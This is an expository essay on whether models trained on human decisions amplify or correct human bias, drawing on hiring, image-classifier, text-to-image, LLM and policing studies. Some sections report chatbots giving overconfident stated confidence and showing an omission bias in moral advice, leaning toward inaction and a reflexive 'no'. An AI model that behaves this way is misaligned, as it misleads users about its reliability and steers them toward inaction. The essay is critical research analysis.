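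Cowgill argues that a little noise is enough to correct a large bias. This holds if "large" refers to the difference between the candidates. If the weaker type were nearly as good, with p₀ at 0.5, the recruiter would have to choose the better type 45% of the time instead of 25%. But a larger hidden benefit requires more noise. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the required standard deviation from about 0.15 to 0.59, so a strong, constant incentive is the hardest kind for the algorithm to correct.

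The correction also depends on having the interview results. A behavioral clone trained only on whom the recruiter chose would be wrong in every row of the table. The recruiter chooses the weaker type more than half the time, so a clone with a threshold rule would always choose it. Cowgill's algorithm can do better because each erratic choice works as a small experiment and the records contain the result. It would do better still if the records also showed who got an interview, because it could then compare the pass rates of 60% and 20% directly, given enough interviews of each type.

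The results may also be biased, for example if interviewers fail some candidates of the better type who deserved to pass. With shocks of 0.2 and the recruiter's choices unchanged, the algorithm comes to prefer the weaker type once interviewers fail just over a quarter of those deserving candidates. If they fail more than two-thirds, no amount of noise in the recruiter's choices can make the algorithm prefer the better type.

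Cowgill argues that biased experts may provide worse training data than novices, because experts tend to be more consistent. Cowgill also notes that an algorithm fits past decisions best where people were consistent, which is where it has the least chance of correcting them. A firm that chooses training data for the best fit will therefore tend to avoid the cases where it has the most to gain.

### An experiment in hiring engineers

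Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of those 800 got an interview automatically, while the rest went through human screeners as usual. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

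On their own, the screeners interviewed about half of the algorithm's picks. The automatic interviews added another 30%, candidates the algorithm selected but the screeners would have rejected. These extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer.

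Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, but the company did not reward engineers for it, partly because doing so would have encouraged inefficient code. The 2020 draft still leaves some comparison figures blank, so the results warrant extra caution.

The gains came mostly from candidates without the usual advantages, such as an elite degree, a referral or previous experience. Screeners had usually rejected such candidates, but not consistently, and the theory predicts an improvement when human decisions are inconsistent in this way. Among the algorithm's picks, the screeners' ratings had some value alone but none once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. When screeners knew that the algorithm had picked a candidate, they agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they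 didn't know.

The algorithm predicted offers, not recruiters' choices, so this is not quite a case of an imitator outperforming the people it imitates. Recruiters still influenced it, because anyone they had turned away counted as a failure. But it could also learn from how their occasional unusual picks had performed, which a model that only copied their choices could not do.

Cowgill suggests that courts might offer the same kind of opportunity, because random assignment sends similar cases to judges with different habits. He cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, which used this randomness to evaluate an algorithm for criminal cases, and he calls its results on demographic bias promising.

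### Screening that explores

A second hiring study found that better predictions can come with selecting a narrower range of people. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One algorithm they built used supervised learning, the standard approach of fitting a model to past examples, to rank applicants by their predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed. Another, an exploring algorithm, gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain.

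Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first, so the true figure is probably between 18% and 22%. It has interviewed few people like the second, so that applicant's range is 5% to 35%. Because the exploring algorithm ranks applicants by the top of the range, it picks the second. The interview's outcome, good or bad, then improves the algorithm's prediction for the next similar applicant.

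| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The supervised algorithm more than tripled the share of interviewees who would be hired, but cut the share who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. The exploring algorithm improved the hiring rate slightly less, but raised the Black and Hispanic share well above the recruiters' level. Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did. The recruiters had therefore been missing many good applicants. The supervised algorithm found some of them but passed over others even more often than the recruiters had.

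The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates. The company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms would have picked, so Li and colleagues inferred how they would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. The estimates would be misleading if screeners could see promise that the résumés didn't show. But the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones. This suggests the screeners couldn't see such promise.

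Smoothing out these recruiters' decisions would probably not have helped much. Among interviewed applicants, those whom recruiters were most likely to select were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less likely. In Goldberg's terms, the recruiters' weights were poor, and a model that imitated the recruiters would have kept those weights. Li and colleagues trained one such model. For the small group of hires with later performance records, its scores tracked job ratings and promotions less well than the scores of the two algorithms trained on hiring results.

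The supervised algorithm had the opposite effect on minority applicants from Cowgill's, which increased the hiring of racial minorities. Perhaps recruiters at the company Cowgill studied had treated those applicants less consistently, which left more evidence of how well they could do. This is only a guess, because the companies, jobs and training methods all differed. At either company, the accidental experiments would stop once a consistent algorithm took over the screening. Li and colleagues' exploring algorithm replaces them with deliberate experiments.

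### Smaller errors and a larger total

Some researchers expect copies to exaggerate human lapses and others expect copies to correct them, but they agree about the mechanism. A copy drops the part of human behavior that it cannot predict, and the result depends on what remains. Both groups can be right about the same model. Glickman and Sharot's network, for example, was more accurate than the people who trained it but had five times their bias.

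Suppose loan officers lend $3,000 too much on average, and their random errors have a standard deviation of $8,000. Their typical error is √(3² + 8²) thousand dollars, or about $8,500. An imitator that removes the random errors but doubles the average excess lends $6,000 too much every time, so its typical error is smaller.

Over 1,000 loans, however, the officers' random errors mostly cancel out. Together they lend about $3 million too much, give or take $250,000, while the copy lends $6 million too much. The copy would therefore do better than the officers on a test of the typical error per loan, but worse in an audit of the whole loan book. A quarterly target pushes every officer in the same direction, so the errors it causes add up across the loan book.

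## Whether reported amplification is real or comes from the comparison

An auditor can fairly compare the officers' $3 million of excess lending with the copy's $6 million because both handled the same kind of loan. Published comparisons are often less fair. Researchers may test a model on material unlike its training data, or compare it with people who had no part in its training. On the third view, much of the reported amplification comes from these mismatches and shrinks when the comparison is fair.

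### Men, women and kitchen ovens

The argument began with image classifiers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each of 212 activities, they took the gender that appeared more often in the training photographs. They then subtracted its share in those photographs from its share in the model's labels for new ones. Three activities show how this works:

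| Activity | More common gender | Share in training photographs | Share in the model's labels | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | Women | 66% | 84% | 18 points |
| Serving | Women | 60% | 88% | 28 points |
| Tuning | Men | 88% | 100% | 12 points |

The measure is the average of the last column, which is about 19 points for these extreme cases. Over all 212 activities, the average was 5.0 points, and slightly fewer than half showed any amplification. A second model, which labeled 66 kinds of object along with the person's gender, averaged 3.6 points.

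Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. Men made up 71% of people in the object photographs but appeared in only 56% of the pictures with an oven, so an oven made it more likely that the person was a woman. The measure still treated ovens as a male object, because men were the majority in those pictures. When the model exaggerated the link between ovens and women, the measure recorded a 10-point reduction in bias.

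The measure also mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's labels. This could happen if the model predicted keyboards because men were present, or predicted men because keyboards were present. The exaggeration came from the second error. Wang and Russakovsky found that when a picture contained a keyboard, the model labeled the person a man 78% of the time, compared with the correct 70%. It labeled keyboards in men's pictures too rarely, in 0.20% of them instead of 0.32%.

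Their replacement measures the two directions separately:

- from group to task: P(model reports the task | group) − P(task | group)
- from task to group: P(model reports the group | task) − P(group | task)

A difference counts as amplification if it strengthens the link in the data and as attenuation if it weakens that link. For the loan office, the "group" could be the files from the last four weeks of the quarter and the "task" approval. The bank can then use the first formula to check whether the model raises approvals in those weeks by more than the officers did.

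The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in the photographs, the 2017 measure nearly doubled, from 1.0 to 1.9 points, as if hiding people's gender had made the model more biased. The new measures showed that people's gender now influenced the object labels less, while objects influenced the gender labels more, because the model had little else to infer gender from.

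In their most informative test, Wang and Russakovsky changed only the object model's cut-off for labeling someone a man. The model had labeled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off until the model's overall share was about right, amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The amplification was real for anyone who used the model with its default cut-off of one half, but it came from the threshold rule, like the bank's jump from 60% to 100%, and could be removed without retraining.

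The result also depends on what counts as the human level. Wang and Russakovsky had FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, choose "he" or "she" for various occupations. The same choices amplified bias by 13.7 points compared with an even split and by 3.7 points compared with Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, but reduced it by 12.5 points compared with US labor statistics.

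Later measures have not settled whether reported amplification is real. In simulations in *DPA* (2024), Wang and Russakovsky's measure stayed at zero whenever the training data were balanced, no matter how biased the model became. A rival measure showed amplification in every case, even when bias had fallen. For image captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) describes a measure whose scores can change with the software used to turn sentences into numbers. Chance also matters, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models with different amounts of bias. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness reported a result without error bars.

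### Amplification under controlled conditions

Some amplification remains when the comparison is fair. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the group-to-task measure on pictures whose bias they could control. They randomly divided categories of pictures into two classes, which the model had to tell apart. They then inverted some of the pictures, like photographic negatives, more often in one class than in the other. With a bias setting of 0.3, for example, they inverted 80% of one class and 20% of the other. Inversion had nothing to do with what a picture showed, but it was a useful clue to the class. The test pictures had the same bias as the training pictures, so a mismatch between them could not explain the results.

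The models consistently amplified the link between inversion and class when inversion predicted the class imperfectly. They did not amplify it when inversion carried no information about the class, and they could not when inversion predicted the class perfectly, because the link was already as strong as possible.

Medium-sized models amplified least, and both smaller and larger models amplified more. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large models can detect both the content and the inversion and use the inversion to become more confident. Amplification was highest with an intermediate amount of training data. It fell when models had more data than that, and also when they had very little, perhaps because they had not learned the link.

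Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models quickly learned to use inversion. They relied on it less as they got better at recognizing the contents, although amplification rose slightly again near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the answer and the contents the misleading clue, the models reduced the bias early in training.

To test this explanation, they blended two pictures into one, the first showing the class and the second showing the group. The models weakened the bias when the group picture was faint and began to amplify it when the group picture was more visible than the class picture.

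If this carries over to loans, a model is more likely to exaggerate the effect of a quarterly target when the date is easy to read from the file and the applicant's merits are not. That is far from certain, because the experiments used small image models choosing between two artificial classes. They also scored final labels, so part of the exaggeration may again come from the cut-off. When Hall and colleagues varied a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, the most accurate model did not amplify least, which should still concern a bank that tunes its model for accuracy.

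### Prompts that don't resemble the training captions

An image generator has no cut-off between "man" and "woman", so any exaggeration needs another explanation. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked for one in Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to classify the faces as male or female. On average, the images from version 1.4 were 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images were.

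But the prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Caption writers also seem to mention gender more when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. As a result, training images whose captions omit gender, as the prompts did, are more stereotyped. Women appeared in 25% of all training images of engineers but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender, which matched the share in the generated images.

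| Training images used for comparison | Amplification |
| --- | --- |
| All those whose captions name the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Those whose captions don't mention gender | 8.7 points |
| Those whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Those that meet both conditions | 4.4 points |

Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.7 points. That figure understates the amplification, because many captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always draws the stated gender. For captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.1 points. Even with the closest matching, two of the four original prompts showed statistically significant amplification. Most of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, but probably not all of it.

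The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 borderline files and write a note on 50 of them, usually to justify a refusal. They approve 20 of the 50 files with notes and 40 of the 50 without. New files reach the model before anyone has written a note, so a model that had learned the officers' habits perfectly would predict an 80% chance of approval. This looks like 20 percentage points of amplification when compared with the officers' overall approval rate of 60%, but it matches their rate on files without notes.

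The bank would still approve too many loans. Likewise, someone who asks Stable Diffusion for a picture of an engineer will write a prompt much like the researchers' and usually get a man. Matching the captions shows that the model distorted its data less than it seemed to, but it doesn't change the pictures people get.

### Chatbots and survey participants

Glickman and Sharot compared their network with the people whose answers had trained it. Researchers can't do this for a chatbot, because it learns from text by millions of writers and then goes through further training. They compare it with new participants instead, so a difference between the chatbot and the participants may have arisen at any stage from the original writing to the finished product.

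In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to language models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, so they did not exaggerate human failings in every case.

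A second experiment, with 474 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Such a model might say no to "Should I report my colleague?" and also to "Should I keep quiet?" If researchers had asked only the first question, they could have mistaken a preference for the word "no" for a preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues varied the wording, which makes their evidence for omission bias stronger. Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, which compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

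A survey of many people and repeated answers from one model are also different kinds of sample. Suppose 60% of people would do nothing in some dilemma, and each person would give the same answer if asked again. A model that always advises doing nothing looks extreme next to the 60%, but so would any single participant. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) notes that language models tend to reproduce the most recurrent patterns in their training text, which would push them toward the majority answer. As with the ten lenders, this matters most when many people rely on the same model.

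The pull toward the majority answer may also help explain an earlier result. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should save. Their preferences were broadly similar to people's, but more uncompromising. But comparisons like this can be fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

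### Who is more overconfident?

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models and people on questions with known answers. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, using a method that made it unlikely the models had seen the questions before. Five models answered the questions and stated how likely their answers were to be right. People recruited online each did the same for ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

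| Who answered | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |

The gap is large, and a difference in ability doesn't explain it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were about as accurate as people. For GPT-3.5, some of the gap may come from the questions. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so a score of 35% suggests that the questions systematically misled the model.

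People differed from the better models in how well they judged the answers they were less sure of. When people were 100% confident, they were right 81% of the time, similar to the estimates of 80% to 86% for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o1. But people also knew when they were guessing. They gave their answer a 50% chance of being right about a third of the time, and 54% of those answers were correct. When GPT-4o's stated confidence fell from 100% to 90%, its estimated accuracy fell from 80% to about 54%.

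The models' confidence varied with their accuracy but stayed near the top of the scale. It is hard to say how much of the gap this narrow range explains, because the study relied on the confidence that models stated. Other researchers calculate confidence from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, which might produce a different gap. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure how overconfident the training text was, so their results show that these models were more overconfident than people, but not that the models had learned overconfidence from people and amplified it.

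The models' confidence affects users. In a second experiment, participants who saw a model's answer became 5.6 to 7 points more accurate. Their overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence.

### The same bias for a different reason

A model can even resemble people on average without having learned their habit. In Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, 110 people each played one of four games. They chose between two options 100 times and saw after every choice what both had paid.

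In the first game, the safe option gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point with 90% probability and lost 10 points with 10% probability, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People still chose the risky option 71% of the time, as though the rare loss hardly mattered. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received the game's history in two different formats, chose it 74% to 90% of the time.

The second game reversed the payoffs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point and occasionally won 10. It was now the better choice, but people took it only 28% of the time. Depending on the format, Gemini took it 14% or 16% of the time, and GPT-4o mini took it 33% or 49% of the time. Across the two games, the models were more extreme than people in six of the eight comparisons.

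This apparent exaggeration of a human bias could also come from a cruder rule, which is to always pick whichever option paid more in the previous round. A player following that rule will choose the risky option about 90% of the time in the first game and 10% in the second, close to the models' rates. Across all four games, the rule matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, but only 67% of people's.

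People reacted to rare events in more complicated ways than the models did. In the first game, people who had just played safe took the risky option next 58% of the time if it had lost 10 points, compared with 48% if it had gained 1. Surprise seems to have made them switch, even toward the option that had just done badly. The models showed no such effect. They appear to have reached a similar bias through a simpler process, so it is a poor description to say that they copied people and exaggerated the result.

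### Does the evidence support "amplifier"?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argued in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026) that bias in AI is "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They write that studies typically find larger effects in models' outputs than in the training data and the humans who produced it, and they cite five studies for this claim.

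Cheung and colleagues' study compared models with survey participants, not with the training data or the people who wrote it. A 2023 study of image generators by Federico Bianchi and co-authors measured amplification against real-world statistics, according to Seshadri and colleagues. The FitBERT results show how much the choice of comparison can matter.

The third, by Valentin Hofmann and co-authors, concerns prejudice against speakers of African American English. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that the models' stereotypes were worse than anything people today willingly say. But people may hold worse views than they willingly state, and a model's training text can include things written long ago. The last two studies, both by Lehr and co-authors, deal with cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o and with models that judge people's character from their faces.

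At least two of the five therefore don't show that models exaggerate their training data. Cheung and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that some models are more biased than survey participants on some questions. That is enough to justify the commentary's call for independent testing, because biased advice does harm wherever the bias came from.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. But measured overconfidence fell from 59 points for GPT-3.5 to 22 for o1. The comparisons with people described here include only models from 2024 or earlier, so they are not evidence of how 2026 models behave.

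### Which stage of training adds the bias

Post-training starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good answers. Preference training then rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral 7B families before and after these stages.

One test measured the certainty effect. People often prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the chances drop to 25% and 20%, they tend to prefer the $4,000. The bias score is the share of choices for the smaller prize when it is certain, minus the share when it isn't. GPT-3 scored 0.00 in its raw form, 0.24 after instruction tuning and 0.67 in a version that also had preference training. With instruction tuning, Mistral rose from 0.03 to 0.29 and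 T5 from 0.09 to 0.17, though T5's change was not statistically significant. Scores also rose in tests of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

The study collected no human scores, so it shows that tuned models were more biased than raw ones, but not that they were more biased than people. Raw models are also an awkward baseline, because a model that ignores the question can have a low bias score without being rational. In one set of tests, raw GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was.

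When the raw Mistral model was given a few unrelated examples of the question format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's score without examples. Tuning may have only taught Mistral to answer the question, which revealed a bias it already had. But the other raw models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this can't explain the whole difference between raw and tuned models.

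Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the idea of a hidden bias directly. They took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

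Tuning did not always increase bias. OLMo's score for the certainty effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13, a slight lean in the opposite direction from people. Its bias toward accepting valid arguments with believable conclusions reversed, from 0.04 to −0.32, while its bias against invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

The evidence for pretraining is suggestive but not strong. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the effect may not come from their pretraining text. The two studies are compatible, because pretraining could determine which biases a model is prone to while tuning determines how strongly they appear.

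Cheung and colleagues came closest to separating imitation from the rest of a chatbot's training. As Dolan describes, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both the strong omission bias and the tendency to say no. The raw model showed neither, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur is the nearest of the three to a model trained on human demonstrations.

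Maier attributes the chatbot's biases to training on what the company and its users considered good behavior. If the people who judge a chatbot's answers prefer cautious advice, their ratings create another unstated incentive, which the model responds to directly rather than by copying people. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't separate instruction tuning from preference training. But it suggests that a chatbot can be more biased than people even if copying people's choices would not have made it so.

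## What the model is trained to predict, and the evidence from policing

The choice of training goal may explain why Centaur lacked the Llama 3.1 chatbot's biases, and it matters just as much when two models learn from the same records. An engineer could use a police department's search records to train one model to predict whom officers will search and another to predict who is carrying something illegal. If the officers were biased against a group, the first model would learn their bias, but the second might be biased in the group's favor.

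### What officers get credit for

A police quota is a set number of stops, tickets or arrests that an officer must make in a given period. At least 22 US states have banned quotas (Edwards and Rushin, 2024, *The Effect of Police Quota Laws*), but supervisors can still pressure officers without naming a number. In 2008, three New York officers began secretly recording their supervisors. The recordings showed supervisors punishing officers who wrote too few tickets or frisked too few people. New York tightened its ban in 2010, but the police department still told supervisors to evaluate officers by their number of summonses, stops and arrests. It called these "performance goals", and a federal judge found it hard to see how they differed from quotas.

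Some cities also want the revenue that enforcement brings in. In 2015, the US Department of Justice concluded that the revenue goals of Ferguson, Missouri, had influenced how often its officers enforced the law and how they did so.

Edwards and Rushin compared highway patrols in four states that restricted quotas between 2010 and 2015 with patrols in six states that had no such law. They also examined about four million pedestrian stops in New York. The bans barely changed how much officers did, and the number of traffic citations rose slightly. They found some evidence that vehicle searches turned up contraband more often after a ban. One possible reason for the small effect is that departments replaced quotas by sharing each officer's numbers internally, which makes officers compete.

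In *The Early Bird Gets the Worm*, Cauley (2018) examined New York police stop-and-frisk records from 2003 to 2016 and found that officers made 10.1% fewer arrests and issued 6.9% fewer summonses in the last two weeks of the month than in the first two. At the loan office, by contrast, the rush came at the end of the quarter. The police seem to have worked hard early on in case they fell short later, then eased off. As the month went on, they also became less likely to stop large people, who Cauley assumes are harder to deal with. The pattern remained after Cauley accounted for the possibility that crime varies over the month because welfare payments arrive near the start.

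The timing may differ elsewhere. *The Truth Behind Ticket Quotas*, in McDowell News, describes a study of state highway patrols which suggests that tickets peak near the middle of the month under a quota and stay fairly level without one. An engineer who looked only for an end-of-month rush would miss both patterns. A model that copied the New York stops could learn to treat the date and a pedestrian's build as relevant to suspicion, with nothing in the records to explain why.

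### One set of searches, three predictions

Search records also don't show whether people who weren't searched were carrying contraband, because officers learn this only by searching. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they are known only for the cases a human chose to act on.

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyzed how this affects a model trained on the records. In their account, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c with every search. A biased officer also gains τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The biased officer therefore searches white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband seems to be at least c, and Black pedestrians whose chance seems to be at least c − τ. Officers judge that chance partly from things missing from the records, such as a person's behavior.

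Suppose that 400 Black and 400 white pedestrians look identical in the records. In each group, officers can tell from people's behavior that 100 have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, 100 have a 10% chance, 100 a 20% chance and 100 a 40% chance. If c is 0.2, officers search 200 of the white pedestrians and find contraband on 60. If τ is 0.1, they search 300 of the Black pedestrians and find it on 70.

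An engineer could train a model on these records in three ways. It could predict whether officers searched a person. It could predict whether a search found contraband, using only people whom officers searched. Or it could use everyone and count those whom officers didn't search as innocent. The table shows what each model would predict for a Black pedestrian:

| Officers' bias (τ) | Chance of being searched | Chance of contraband, learned from searched people only | Chance of contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent |
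| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 23% | 18% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 19% | 19% |

For white pedestrians, the predictions stay at the values in the first row. As officers become more biased, the model trained only on searched people rates Black pedestrians as less risky, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The other two models inherit the bias. Behavioral cloning is the model that predicts whether officers will search someone, and Cowgill's hiring algorithm corresponds to the model that counts unsearched people as innocent.

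Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold in general. Their proof treats a person's risk as the average risk of everyone with the same record, plus an adjustment, up or down, for what the officer sees. Officers search people whose adjustment is above a threshold, and bias lowers that threshold for Black pedestrians.

A model trained only on searched people predicts the average risk plus the average adjustment among people above the line. Lowering the line brings in less suspicious people, so this prediction falls or stays the same. The chance of being searched is the share of people above the line, so it rises or stays the same. Officers also catch everyone they would have caught before and perhaps some others, so the share of all pedestrians found with contraband cannot fall either.

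Bias reversal doesn't make the model accurate. In the example, 19% of each group carries contraband. When τ is 0.1, the model trained on searched people estimates 23% for Black pedestrians and 30% for white pedestrians. Both estimates are too high because officers mostly search people who look suspicious. The error is larger for white pedestrians because officers are choosier about which of them to search.

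The theorems also don't establish whether a model exaggerates the human disparity. The model that predicts searches gives Black pedestrians a 75% chance of being searched and white pedestrians a 50% chance, the same as the officers' rates. Exaggeration requires a further step, such as a threshold rule. With a cut-off of 60%, the department would search all of the Black pedestrians and none of the white ones, which would widen the officers' gap from 25 points to 100. A threshold can also exaggerate the reversal produced by the model trained on searched people. If the department used that model with a cut-off of 25%, it would search all of the white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

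A quota can take the place of τ. If an extra search is worth more to officers early in the month, they will search on weaker suspicion then and find contraband less often. A model trained to predict searches would predict more of them early in the month, while one trained on the results of searches would rate people stopped then as less risky. The improvement in vehicle searches after quota bans fits this account. But if the account is right, officers should also search less after a ban, and Edwards and Rushin found little sign that police activity fell.

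### Adding bias to New York's records

Search records don't show how biased the officers were, so Rambachan and Roth added a known amount of bias to real records. They started from New York's stop-and-frisk data for 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches, and kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people. They used one part of the data to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband from age, build, location and similar details, and from the officer's stated reason for the stop.

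In the other part, they kept the half of the searches that seemed most likely to succeed and treated the rest as if they had never happened. They set a lower threshold for Black people, which raised the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to as much as 95%. They then trained the three kinds of model without the officers' stated reasons and counted how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half. As the added bias grew, that number fell for the model trained only on searched people and rose for the other two.

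The simulation included only people whom New York officers had searched, so the data already reflected whatever biases and targets those officers had. The simulation therefore shows the effect of increasing bias from an unknown starting level. The officers' stated reasons are also an imperfect record of what they saw, because an officer under pressure to make stops may choose a reason afterward.

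### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal depends on officers seeing something that isn't in the records. If the records contained everything the officers saw, a model trained on searched people would learn the true risk of similar people, however biased the officers were.

The result also depends on the kind of bias. In the model, officers estimate risk correctly and then apply a lower threshold to one group. Rambachan and Roth show that, under mild conditions, the result still holds if the officers' estimates contain random errors. But they warn that it might not hold if officers relied on stereotypes or were worse at judging one group than another.

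Leaving race out of the data may not matter if other details reveal it. If they don't, the effect can change direction. For instance, the Black pedestrians whom officers search only because of bias might have records that look like those of most white pedestrians. The low success rate of these searches would then mainly lower the model's risk predictions for white pedestrians.

The most fragile assumption is that officers honestly report what they find. Suppose that, with τ at 0.1, officers plant contraband on a tenth of the searched Black pedestrians who have none. That adds 23 false finds to the 70 real ones and raises the recorded success rate from 23% to 31%. This is just above the 30% for white pedestrians, so the reversal disappears.

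Quotas make this assumption less reliable because they reward officers for recording an offense whether or not it happened. A laboratory can test a bag of suspected drugs, but a summons for disorderly conduct may rest only on the officer's word. For offenses like that, a model trained to predict the outcome is really predicting the officer's decision.

### Patrols that follow their own records

The records discussed so far do not change, but a police department adds to its records every day. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. If officers patrol where the software forecasts crime, they will discover crimes there, and those crimes become data for the next forecast.

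Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a simple model of predictive policing with one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn of colored balls represents the crime records, with a red ball for each crime in A and a black ball for each crime in B. Every day, the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color.

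Suppose that A and B have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because officers used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on 60% of days and so makes about 60% of new discoveries there. The share of red balls drifts at random and eventually settles, usually within ten percentage points of 60%. On average, collecting more data neither strengthens nor corrects the original skew toward A.

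The result is different if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. To match the crime rates, the officer should spend 52% of days in B. When half of the balls are black, 52% of new balls are black. When 52% are black, 55% of new ones are, and when 90% are black, 91% of new ones are. The black share is always higher among new balls than among existing ones. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up going only to B.

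With such a small difference in crime rates, a department starting with 100 balls of each color would need to record roughly 14,000 more crimes before B's share reached even 60%. At one patrol a day, that would take more than 350 years. The loop runs faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the department discards old records, which makes each new crime count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated a version that discarded 1% of its balls each day, using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share climbed toward 100% over simulations of 1,000 days.

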